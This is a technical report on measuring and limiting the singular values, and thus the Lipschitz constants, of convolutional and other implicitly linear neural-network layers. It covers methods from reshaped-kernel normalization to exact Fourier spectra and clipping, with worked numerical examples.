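# Bounding the Lipschitz constants of implicitly linear layers by controlling their singular values

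## Layers as linear maps, and how singular values limit sensitivity

The Lipschitz constant of a neural network is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. A neural network consists of layers, which are functions applied one after another. Most of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) belong to layers that multiply their input by a matrix and add a constant. Such a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its matrix. This value is routine to compute from the matrix, but in many layers, especially the convolutions of image-recognition networks, the software never builds the matrix. It applies a few shared weights repeatedly instead, and the full matrix would often be too large to store. Methods for measuring and limiting the singular values of these layers therefore have to work without the matrix.

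### Adversarial examples and the Lipschitz constant

Interest in the sensitivity of neural networks grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that tiny changes to an image can change a classifier's answer. To make these altered images, which they named adversarial examples, they picked a wrong label and used a numerical optimizer to reduce both the size of the change and the network's error measured against that label. With AlexNet, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, this produced images that look unaltered to a person but that the network labels "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

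Random noise is far less harmful than tailored changes. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero with tailored changes whose standard deviation was about 0.06. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half of the answers were still right. The direction of a change can evidently matter more than its size.

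Researchers who test a defense against such changes usually report both clean accuracy and attack accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly, and attack accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a particular attack has altered them. A stronger attack may lower attack accuracy, so some researchers also report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a proof that no change to the input up to a given size alters the classification.

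Proofs of that kind need a limit on how far the output can move, and the Lipschitz constant supplies one. For a function f it is the smallest number L such that

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y.

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The sine function has Lipschitz constant 1 because its slope never exceeds 1. The function x² has no Lipschitz constant on the whole number line because its slope grows without limit. A function whose constant is at most 1 is called 1-Lipschitz, which means it never moves two points further apart.

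The exact Lipschitz constant of a whole network is usually impractical to compute. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing it is NP-hard even for two linear layers with a ReLU between them (ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero). No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Because an estimate below the constant gives no guarantee, people instead compute a Lipschitz bound, which is any number proved to be at least as large as the constant. A bound that is too high still gives a valid guarantee, but a weaker one.

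### Singular values

A linear layer computes f(x) = Mx + b, where M is a matrix and b, the bias, is a fixed vector. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive its Lipschitz constant directly from the definition. The bias cancels in the difference of two outputs:

f(x) − f(y) = M(x − y).

The singular values of M determine how much it can lengthen a vector. For every matrix M there is a set of perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂, …, vₙ, each of length 1, whose images under M are also perpendicular. M multiplies the length of vᵢ by a factor σᵢ ≥ 0, so Mvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ for some output direction uᵢ of length 1. These factors are the singular values, listed from largest to smallest. The full list is the layer's spectrum, and σ₁ is the spectral norm of M. M maps a ball of radius 1 to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one) whose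 half-axes have lengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.

To see that σ₁ is the Lipschitz constant, write the input difference in terms of these directions, x − y = a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ. Because the directions are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem applies before and after the multiplication:

‖x − y‖² = a₁² + … + aₙ²

‖M(x − y)‖² = σ₁²a₁² + … + σₙ²aₙ² ≤ σ₁² ‖x − y‖².

No input difference grows by more than σ₁. A difference that points along v₁ grows by exactly σ₁, so no smaller number would do.

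The same formula shows why random noise is a weak attack on a single layer. The noise spreads evenly over all n directions, so its typical magnification is the root mean square of the singular values, which may be far below σ₁. An attacker who knows v₁ can perturb the input in that direction and get the full factor of σ₁. In an orthogonal layer, a linear layer built so that all its singular values equal 1, both factors are 1.

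### Convolution as an implicitly linear layer

A dense (fully connected) layer stores M as an ordinary table of weights. A convolution stores far fewer weights. It slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across the input. At each position, it multiplies every kernel weight by the input value beneath it and adds up the products to get one output value (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016, *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*). A color image has three channels (red, green and blue), and deeper layers often have hundreds. Each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own kernel, and the layer sums the results over the input channels.

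Stride and padding determine where the kernel is applied. The stride is the distance between successive kernel positions, so a stride of 2 skips every other position. Padding supplies values where the kernel would extend past the edge of the input. Zero padding uses zeros, while circular padding uses values from the opposite side. With an input of length i, a kernel of length k, p zeros added at each end and a stride of s, the output has length (i + 2p − k)/s + 1, rounded down.

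A convolution is a linear map, since every output value is a fixed weighted sum of input values, so it can be written as a matrix. Dumoulin and Visin write out the matrix for a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 image without padding. It has 4 rows and 16 columns, and each row contains the nine kernel weights and seven zeros, with the weights shifted from one row to the next. At realistic sizes the matrix becomes unmanageable. A convolution with 3 × 3 kernels, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On a 32 × 32 image, zero-padded to keep the output the same size, its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. That is about 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

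Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, call a layer implicitly linear if it computes f(x) = Mx + b, whether or not M is available explicitly. This definition includes dense layers as a trivial case. Convolutions are the important case, and this report uses the term for layers like them, for which the software never stores M.

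Implicitly linear layers are different from "implicit layers", which *Monotone operator equilibrium networks* (2020) defines by a condition that the output must satisfy, such as a nonlinear equation, rather than by a computation to carry out. A current example is the deep equilibrium model, used in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026). Its output z for an input u is a solution of z = f(z, u), which the software typically finds by iteration. Implicit layers are generally not linear, and the methods for implicitly linear layers do not apply to them as a whole.

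### A small example: the kernel (1, 2, 1)

Take a signal of four numbers, one channel, a stride of 1 and the kernel (1, 2, 1). Each output is twice the value at its own position plus the values of the two neighbors. The two kinds of padding give these matrices:

```
circular padding        zero padding

  2  1  0  1             2  1  0  0
  1  2  1  0             1  2  1  0
  0  1  2  1             0  1  2  1
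  1  0  1  2             0  0  1  2
```

They differ only in two corner entries, where circular padding makes the first and last positions neighbors.

With circular padding, the singular values are easy to check by hand. The constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) is stretched by a factor of 4, to (4, 4, 4, 4). The signals (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both double, and the alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes zero. These four inputs are perpendicular to one another, and so are their nonzero images, so the singular values are 4, 2, 2 and 0. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 4, whereas random noise typically grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.45. The 2 repeats because, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove, all singular values except at most two come in equal pairs in a circularly padded convolution with a single input or output channel.

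Zero padding changes every singular value in the list. The constant signal becomes (3, 4, 4, 3), because each end position has lost a neighbor, and its stretch is about 3.54. The most stretched input is larger in the middle, proportional to (1, 1.618, 1.618, 1). The singular values are 2 + 2cos(kπ/5) for k = 1, 2, 3, 4, or about 3.618, 2.618, 1.382 and 0.382. All four are distinct. None is zero, so the zero-padded layer loses no information, whereas the circular layer maps the alternating signal to zero.

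Using the circular spectrum for the zero-padded layer overstates σ₁ by about 11 percent here. The gap shrinks on longer signals, and at length 32 the zero-padded σ₁ is already 3.991. The stride also changes the singular values. With circular padding and a stride of 2, only the first and third rows of the matrix remain, and the singular values are √8 (about 2.83) and 2.

### Applying the transpose without the matrix

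Methods for finding singular values need to multiply vectors by M and by its transpose Mᵀ, which is M with rows and columns exchanged. Running the layer without its bias multiplies a vector by M. Automatic differentiation, which deep-learning software already uses to compute derivatives for gradient descent, multiplies a vector by Mᵀ.

In reverse mode, automatic differentiation software first runs the function forward and records each elementary operation. It then works backward through the record to compute how much each input contributed to the outputs. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) shows that starting the backward pass with a vector r yields Jᵀr, where J is the function's matrix of partial derivatives. For a linear layer, J is M, so the backward pass returns Mᵀr.

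The stride-2 layer from the example has outputs y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₄ and y₂ = x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄. The backward pass starts with values r₁ and r₂ at the two outputs. The input x₁ receives 2r₁ because it appears only in y₁, with weight 2, and x₂ receives r₁ + r₂ because it appears in both outputs with weight 1. Doing the same for x₃ and x₄ gives (2r₁, r₁ + r₂, 2r₂, r₁ + r₂), which is Mᵀr. The calculation never needed the table of entries, and it would work the same way for any stride or padding. According to the survey, a backward pass typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the function, and always less than six times as much.

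Applying M and then Mᵀ multiplies the part of a vector along vᵢ by σᵢ². The power method repeats this until the direction with the largest factor dominates, and M stretches that direction by σ₁.

### How the bounds of layers combine

Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L₁ and that g, with constant L₂, acts on its output. Applying the definition twice gives

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L₂ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂L₁ ‖x − y‖.

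Composition therefore multiplies bounds. A typical classifier alternates linear layers with activation functions, which are simple nonlinear functions such as ReLU that act on the output of each linear layer. If the activation functions are 1-Lipschitz, they contribute factors of at most 1, and a network with K linear layers satisfies

L ≤ σ₁(M₁) × σ₁(M₂) × … × σ₁(M_K).

This is the product bound, which Scaman and Virmaux trace to the 2013 work of Szegedy and colleagues, who listed upper bounds for the eight linear layers of AlexNet. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and the product of all eight is about 790,000. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. The product equals the true constant only if the most stretched output of each layer lines up with the direction that the next layer stretches most.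 Otherwise, it can be far too high.

The usual target for each layer is 1 because the layers' limits multiply. Gouk and colleagues note that if every layer has limit λ, the network's limit is λ to the power of its depth. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.1 can therefore magnify a change in the input by up to about 6.7 times, while a limit of 1 per layer keeps the network's limit at 1 for any depth.

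The bound must also include the Lipschitz constants of the activation functions. A recent survey, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026), lists constants for the common ones. ReLU and tanh have constant 1. The sigmoid has constant 1/4, which Scaman and Virmaux had given as 1, and softmax has constant 1/2, which Gouk and colleagues had given as 1. The older figures were valid bounds but higher than necessary. GELU has a constant of about 1.13, so twelve GELU steps multiply a network's bound by roughly 4.3, a factor that a product of spectral norms alone would omit.

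Many modern networks contain residual blocks, which add a block's input to the output of its inner layers: x + φ(x). For a sum of two functions, the triangle inequality gives

‖(f + g)(x) − (f + g)(y)‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (L₁ + L₂) ‖x − y‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a sum of functions is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants. A residual block outputs x + φ(x), where φ is the composition of its inner layers. The identity map has constant 1, so the block's constant is at most 1 + L, where L is the product of the inner layers' bounds. With L = 1, the block reaches this bound if φ(x) = x, since the output is then 2x. If φ(x) = −x, the output is always zero, so the true constant is 0 even though the bound is still 2.

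Limiting the Lipschitz constant of every inner layer to 1 is thus not enough to make a residual network 1-Lipschitz. Each block can still double a change in its input, so a chain of eight blocks has a bound of 2⁸ = 256. Halving the sum fixes this, because the block (x + φ(x))/2 has the bound (1 + L)/2, which is 1 when L is 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues use this variant in their experiments with ResNet-18, a widely used residual network, as did several groups before them.

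### Batch normalization as a linear map

Convolutions in such networks usually come with another layer that can magnify changes. Batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, standardizes each channel and then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β. During training the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples, so the output for one image depends on the others in the batch. Once training is over, the software uses fixed estimates of both, and the layer computes

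y = γ / √(variance + ε) · x + constant

for each channel, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. All positions within a channel share the same factor. The matrix of this map is diagonal, with these factors as its entries, and the singular values of a diagonal matrix are the absolute values of its entries. The spectral norm of batch normalization is therefore the largest value of |γ| / √(variance + ε) over all channels. (Gouk and colleagues give the same formula without the ε.)

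Ordinary training does nothing to keep batch normalization's scaling factors small. For example, a channel with a variance of 0.01 and γ = 1 is scaled by a factor of about 10. A network whose convolutions all have spectral norm 1 may therefore still be very sensitive if batch normalization follows them.

Convolution and batch normalization are both linear after training, so applying one after the other is a single linear map. The spectral norm of this map may be well below the product of the two layers' norms. For example, suppose a convolution multiplies two channels by 1 and 0.1, and batch normalization then multiplies them by 1 and 10, respectively. The layers have norms 1 and 10, but together they leave every input unchanged, so their composition has norm 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore argue that limiting batch normalization on its own may restrict a network more than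 necessary.

### Lowering a spectrum

The circular example has singular values 4, 2, 2, 0, and the target is to reduce σ₁ from 4 to c = 2. Clipping lowers only the singular values above 2, which gives 2, 2, 2, 0. Rescaling divides all the weights by 2, which gives 2, 1, 1, 0, so it also halves the two singular values that were already at the target.

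## From reshaped kernels to exact convolution spectra, 2013 to 2019

The product bound suggests making a network less sensitive by lowering the spectral norm of each layer during training. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues proposed a penalty on each layer's bound but did not test one. They also gave a formula for the spectral norm of a convolution and used it for their AlexNet bounds. The formula takes the Fourier transform of every kernel, which gives one number per frequency describing how the kernel acts on waves of that frequency. For each frequency, it arranges these numbers in a small matrix with one row per output channel. The spectral norm is the largest singular value of any of these matrices. A stride makes some frequencies indistinguishable in the output, so the formula puts the numbers for those frequencies side by side in the same matrix.

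The training methods that appeared in 2017 treated the kernel weights as a small ordinary matrix and used that matrix's spectral norm instead of this formula. That norm is easier to compute, but it is a different quantity from the convolution's spectral norm. Exact methods for convolutions followed in 2018.

### Spectral norms and generalization

By 2017, generalization had become a second reason to limit spectral norms, besides adversarial examples. A network generalizes well if its error on new data is close to its error on the training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved an upper bound on the error on new data that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms.

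Their bound uses the margin of each training input, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. For a network with 1-Lipschitz activation functions and weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, and for any margin γ > 0, the bound has the form

error on new inputs ≤ (share of training inputs with margin at most γ) + ‖X‖R / (γn),

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a further term that shrinks like 1/√n. Here n is the number of training inputs, and ‖X‖² is the sum of their squared lengths. The bound holds with high probability over the choice of training data. The factor R is

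R = σ₁(A₁) × … × σ₁(A_L) × ( Σᵢ (rᵢ / σ₁(Aᵢ))^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where rᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ. The first part is the product bound on the Lipschitz constant. The second part does not change when all the weights of a layer grow by the same factor.

The bound must divide R by the margin γ because large margins alone are uninformative. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any classification, but it also doubles R, so R/γ stays the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) compares the bound with a version that lacks the norms and concludes that only the normalized version is valid.

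Bartlett and colleagues compared this theory with an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They trained it once with the real labels and once with random labels, which a network can only memorize. The product of spectral norms closely tracked the gap between test and training error. It kept growing after that gap had leveled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. Nobody had constrained the norms in these networks, so this correlation doesn't show whether forcing them down improves test error. Weight decay, a standard penalty on the sum of all squared weights, had no visible effect on the normalized margins.

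### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, published one of the first training methods that holds every hidden layer's Lipschitz constant near 1. For a dense layer whose matrix W has no more rows than columns, they keep the rows perpendicular and of length 1, which makes all the singular values equal to 1. After each ordinary training update they apply a correction:

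W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction keeps the singular directions of W and changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. This leaves a value of 1 unchanged, lowers a value of 2, and raises a value of 0.5. Cisse and colleagues used a β of 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, so a singular value near 1 needs about 1,150 corrections, or three passes through the training data, to halve its distance from 1. The constraint therefore holds only approximately, though in their histograms the singular values of a trained dense network lie close to 1.

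For a convolution, they first "unfold" the input by copying the values under the kernel at each position into a column. The convolution is then an ordinary matrix product. Its matrix W has one row for each output channel, containing all the kernel weights that feed that channel. With a one-dimensional kernel of length k, unfolding copies each input value at most k times, so it lengthens a vector by at most √k. Hence

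σ₁(layer) ≤ √k · σ₁(W).

For the kernel (1, 2, 1), W is the single row (1, 2, 1), whose spectral norm is its Euclidean length, √6. The bound is √3 × √6, or about 4.24, which is 6 percent above the true norm of 4 with circular padding. With a two-dimensional 3 × 3 kernel, the unfolding copies each value up to nine times, so the factor is 3 instead of √3. Parseval networks divide the layer's output by this factor to keep the layer's norm below 1.

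The method also replaces the sum x + φ(x) in residual blocks with a weighted average of x and φ(x), using learned, nonnegative weights that sum to 1. If φ is 1-Lipschitz, so is the average. Equal weights give the halved sum, (x + φ(x))/2.

Cisse and colleagues tested the method on wide residual networks, which have many channels per layer. They attacked these networks with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the network's error. They measured the size of the change as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 40 decibels, the length of the change vector is 1 percent of the length of the image vector, and at 33 decibels it is about 2.2 percent.

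| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy, about 40 dB | Attack accuracy, about 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 95.49% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 79.23% | 56.71% | 51.78% |

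(CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images in 100 classes. In adversarial training, half of each batch consisted of attacked images.)

The constraint improved accuracy on these two datasets, both on clean images and under attack. On a third dataset, photographs of house numbers, clean accuracy fell slightly, from 98.38 to 98.13 percent. Adversarial training helped far more against the larger attack, and combining the two methods was not always an improvement. On CIFAR-100 at 33 decibels, the combination reached only 39.56 percent. All the attack results come from a single-step attack.

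### Penalizing and dividing by the spectral norm

Parseval networks push every singular value toward 1, including the small ones. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalize only the largest by adding (λ/2) Σ σ₁(W)², summed over the layers, to the training objective. The gradient of σ₁²/2 is σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the left and right singular vectors for σ₁. Ignoring the data loss, a training step with learning rate η therefore multiplies σ₁ by 1 − ηλ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Weight decay instead penalizes the sum of all the squared singular values, so it shrinks a layer in every direction.

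Yoshida and Miyato use the power method to find σ₁, u₁ and v₁. A full run at every training step would be slow, but the weights change little between steps, so they do just one iteration per step, starting from the last v. For a convolution with a input channels, b output channels and kernels of size k × k, they arrange the weights as a matrix of b rows and ak² columns and apply the power method to it. This is the same matrix W as in Parseval networks, but without the correction factor.

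They compared the penalty with ordinary training, weight decay and adversarial training on four combinations of network and dataset. With batches of 4,096 images, the penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four. For example, a DenseNet (a network whose layers receive the outputs of all earlier layers in their block) reached 69.7 percent on CIFAR-100, against 67.1 percent with weight decay and 63.9 percent with neither. With batches of 64, weight decay was slightly better than the penalty in two of the four.

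A penalty lowers σ₁ but doesn't set it to a specific value. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) sets it to 1 by replacing W with W/σ₁(W) wherever the network applies the layer. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator separates the two perfectly, its gradient can vanish and the generator stops learning. Limiting the discriminator's Lipschitz constant is meant to prevent this.

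Miyato and colleagues again estimate σ₁ with one step of the power method per update. They also differentiate through the division by σ₁ during training, which subtracts a multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ from the gradient and discourages the layer from becoming too sensitive in one direction. An older technique, weight normalization, gives every row of W length 1. This fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer can stretch one direction strongly only by stretching the others less. In the trained discriminators, weight normalization left most layers with a few large singular values, while spectral normalization kept the singular values more evenly spread.

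On CIFAR-10, images generated with spectral normalization had an inception score, a measure of quality and variety, of 7.42, compared with 6.84 for weight normalization and 6.68 for a penalty on the discriminator's gradient. Real images score 11.24. A penalty that pushes all singular values toward 1 did about as well as spectral normalization, at 7.40. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Miyato and colleagues found that training without normalization collapsed early, whereas spectral normalization produced recognizable images with a single generator and discriminator. The method is still in use. Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination*, list it among the practical ways to keep a discriminator approximately 1-Lipschitz.

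### What reshaping gets wrong

For convolutions, Miyato and colleagues divide the kernel by the norm of its reshaped matrix, as Yoshida and Miyato did. This can leave the layer with a Lipschitz constant above 1. For example, the kernel (1, 2, 1) reshapes to a single row with norm √6, about 2.449. Dividing by this norm gives the kernel (0.408, 0.816, 0.408), which has a reshaped norm of exactly 1. With circular padding, however, the layer multiplies a constant signal by 0.408 + 0.816 + 0.408, or about 1.63, which is its Lipschitz constant.

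The reshaped matrix maps the input values under the kernel at one position to the output there. In the full layer, the positions overlap, so one input value contributes to several outputs. An input that the kernel stretches strongly at every position, such as a constant signal here, is therefore stretched more by the layer than by the reshaped matrix at any single position.

Miyato and colleagues remark in a footnote that the true norm depends on stride and padding, but that the answer differs only by a predefined constant. However, the ratio of the true norm to the reshaped kernel's norm also depends on the weights, so no fixed correction is exact for every kernel. With circular padding, the ratio is 1 for the kernel (0, 1, 0), about 1.63 for (1, 2, 1) and √3, about 1.73, for (1, 1, 1).

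The unfolding argument of Cisse and colleagues bounds the ratio of the true norm to the reshaped norm by √3 for a one-dimensional kernel of length 3, and by 3 for a 3 × 3 kernel. With circular padding and a stride of 1, the ratio is also at least 1. For one output channel, applying Mᵀ to a signal that is 1 at a single output position and 0 elsewhere gives the kernel weights, with zeros elsewhere, so Mᵀ stretches this signal by the reshaped norm. Since M and Mᵀ have the same spectral norm, the norm of M is at least the reshaped norm. With several output channels, the same argument works for the combination of channels that the reshaped matrix stretches most. Dividing by the reshaped norm therefore leaves a 3 × 3 layer with a true norm between 1 and 3.

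The errors multiply with depth. In a network of ten layers, each with the normalized (1, 2, 1) kernel followed by a ReLU, a constant positive signal stays constant and positive, so the ReLUs don't alter it and each layer multiplies it by 1.63. The network therefore magnifies a change in that constant by a factor of about 135, although the product of its reshaped norms is 1. A GAN discriminator may still train well, since training requires only some restraint on its sensitivity, but a certificate of robustness based on these norms would be false.

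### Rescaling with transposed convolution

Gouk and colleagues pointed out the error in 2018. They built the true matrices of single-channel convolutions with random kernels and found that their spectral norms were very different from those of the reshaped kernels. They also showed that the power method can be run without either matrix, by applying the convolution itself instead of multiplying by M, and a transposed convolution, which deep-learning software already provides, instead of multiplying by Mᵀ. Since these are the layer's own operations, the calculation accounts for its stride and padding.

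In the circular example, the layer turns the starting signal (1, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 1, 0, 1), so the first estimate of σ₁ is √6, which equals the reshaped norm. Applying the transpose gives (6, 4, 2, 4), which the layer stretches by a factor of 3.830. After one more round, the signal is (72, 64, 56, 64), already close to constant, and the estimate is 3.988.

Gouk and colleagues treat the limit on each layer as a hard constraint. After a training update, if a layer's norm exceeds the limit λ, they divide its weights by σ₁/λ, which shrinks all its singular values by the same factor. This usually adds little computation because only one vector has to pass through the layer, whereas training passes a whole batch of images. They also limit the Lipschitz constant under other measures of distance, which requires no iteration. If distance is the largest change in any single entry, a circular convolution's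 Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute kernel weights feeding any one output channel.

A second method by the same group, *MaxGain* (2018), replaces the power method with measurements on training data. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) describes the method as finding the largest ratio of a layer's output size to its input size in the current batch, then scaling the layer down if that ratio is too high. The batch may not include the direction the layer stretches most, so limiting the ratio does not bound the layer's Lipschitz constant.

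Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, also run the power method with convolution and transposed convolution, for any stride and padding. They were concerned that adversarial training works much better on training images than on test images, and they proved bounds on test error under three attacks. The bounds contain the product of spectral norms and an additional term for the attack. That term vanishes when the norms are small enough. The proofs for attacked networks require smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although it gave similar results in practice.

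In their experiments with AlexNet on CIFAR-10, adding spectral normalization to adversarial training raised attack accuracy by 9 percentage points against a one-step attack and by 11 against its iterative version. The gain was 4 points against a third attack, which penalizes the size of the change to the input instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Attack accuracy also improved for almost all of their other combinations of dataset, network and attack. Unlike the Parseval experiments, these include multi-step attacks, but they still measure attack accuracy, not certified accuracy.

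The early methods differ in the number by which they would divide the example's weights:

| Estimate of σ₁ for (1, 2, 1), circular padding | Value | True norm after dividing by it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the reshaped kernel | 2.449 | 1.63 |
| Reshaped norm times √3, as in Parseval networks | 4.243 | 0.94 |
| Power method on the layer itself, after convergence | 4 | 1 |

### The exact spectrum from the Fourier transform

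The power method finds only the largest singular value, σ₁, but clipping needs every singular value above the target, along with its singular vectors. Sedghi and colleagues compute all the singular values of a convolution with circular padding and a stride of 1.

Consider one channel first. The convolution computes yⱼ = Σₚ Kₚxⱼ₊ₚ, where position numbers wrap around after n. Let ω = e^(2πi/n), the complex number that makes one nth of a turn around the unit circle, and take as input the wave with entries xⱼ = ω^(jk) for some whole number k. The output is

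yⱼ = Σₚ Kₚ ω^((j+p)k) = (Σₚ Kₚ ω^(pk)) · ω^(jk).

The sum in parentheses does not depend on j, so the output is the input wave multiplied by a single number, the Fourier transform of the kernel at frequency k. This calculation requires circular padding, which continues the wave smoothly from the last position to the first. Zero padding cuts the wave off at the edges, so the calculation fails there.

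There are n such waves, for k = 0 to n − 1, and they are perpendicular to one another. They and their multiples satisfy the definition of singular directions, so the singular values are the absolute values of the Fourier transform. For the kernel (1, 2, 1), with offsets −1, 0 and 1, the transform is

ω^(−k) + 2 + ω^k = 2 + 2cos(2πk/n).

At n = 4 this gives 4, 2, 0 and 2, matching the spectrum found by hand. The constant signal is the wave with k = 0, and the alternating signal is the wave with k = 2. The two signals that double are the real and imaginary parts of the wave with k = 1. The same argument works for images, using waves with both a horizontal and a vertical frequency.

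With several channels, each pair of an input channel and an output channel has its own kernel and so its own Fourier transform. Suppose every input channel contains the same wave, with amplitudes y₁, …, yₘ. Each kernel multiplies the wave by a number, and the layer adds the results, so every output channel again contains that wave. The output amplitudes are Py, where P is the matrix of the kernels' transforms at this frequency. Waves of different frequencies never mix, which gives the theorem of Sedghi and colleagues that the singular values of the layer are the singular values of these small matrices, collected over all frequencies. For an n × n image with m input and m output channels, there are n² matrices of size m × m, which yield mn² singular values.

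For example, suppose a layer has two input channels and one output channel. It applies the filter (1, 2, 1) to the first channel, multiplies the second by 3, and adds the results. On a signal of length 4, the matrices for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are (4, 3), (2, 3), (0, 3) and (2, 3). Each has one row, so its only singular value is its Euclidean norm. The layer's nonzero singular values are therefore 5, 3.61, 3 and 3.61, and its spectral norm is 5. The reshaped kernel is the row (1, 2, 1, 0, 3, 0), whose norm is √15, or about 3.87.

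At a stride of 1, the small matrices are the same as those in Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 formula, which used only the largest singular value among them. According to Sedghi and colleagues, Bibi and others independently found a closely related theorem.

The theorem makes the calculation practical. Computing the Fourier transforms of m² kernels takes O(n²m² log n) steps, and decomposing n² matrices of size m × m takes O(n²m³). Together this is

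O(n²m²(m + log n)), against O(n⁶m³) for decomposing the layer's full matrix.

For 64 channels and a 32 × 32 image, these expressions come to about 290 million and 280 trillion, a ratio of roughly one million. Running a layer with k × k kernels takes O(n²m²k²) steps, so by the same rough count, computing the whole spectrum of a 3 × 3 layer takes about as many steps as running the layer on eight images. The calculation takes two lines of Python with the numerical library NumPy. Sedghi and colleagues checked the result against decompositions of the full matrix on layers small enough to allow it.

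They also applied the method to a published residual network trained on ImageNet. The layers nearest the input had the largest spectral norms, and most layers had at least 10,000 singular values of 1 or more. Reducing only the largest singular value in such a layer would barely lower its spectral norm, because many others are nearly as large.

Most convolutional networks use zero padding, and the circular spectrum only approximates theirs, with an error that later work measured and bounded. Sedghi and colleagues also leave out larger strides for simplicity, although the 2013 formula shows how the Fourier approach can include them.

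### Clipping a convolution and cutting it back to size

Once the singular values and directions are known, clipping is simple in principle. For any matrix, replacing every singular value σ by the smaller of σ and c gives the closest matrix with spectral norm at most c, where closeness means the sum of squared differences between entries. Sedghi and colleagues carry this out in four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform of every kernel and form the small matrix for each frequency.
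2. Decompose each matrix and lower any singular value above c to c.
3. Transform back to obtain new kernels.
4. Set every weight outside the original kernel size to zero.

The fourth step is necessary because the clipped map is still a circular convolution, but its kernels may be as large as the image.

The kernel (1, 2, 1) on a signal of length 4, used earlier, has transform 4, 2, 0, 2 at the four frequencies. Clipping with a target of c = 3 changes this to 3, 2, 0, 2, and transforming back gives the kernel (0.75, 1.75, 0.75, −0.25). Lowering the transform by 1 at frequency zero subtracts 1/4 from every position of the kernel, including the fourth, where the weight was zero. The new kernel has norm 3, as intended, but it has four entries. Cutting it back to three gives (0.75, 1.75, 0.75), whose norm is 3.25. Its other singular values are 1.75, 1.75 and 0.25, so the cut also changes the singular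 values that clipping did not.

Repeating the two steps brings the norm closer to the target. Each round subtracts a quarter of the remaining excess from each of the three weights, which leaves a quarter of the excess. The norm falls from 4 to 3.25, then to 3.0625. Each weight loses 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 in total, so the kernel converges to (2/3, 5/3, 2/3), with singular values 3, 1.67, 1.67 and 0.33. No three-entry kernel in this example has the ideal clipped spectrum of 3, 2, 2 and 0. Rescaling the original kernel to a norm of 3 would give (0.75, 1.5, 0.75), with singular values 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.

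One round also falls short on longer signals. On a signal of length 32, it reduces the norm of the same kernel from 4 to about 3.39.

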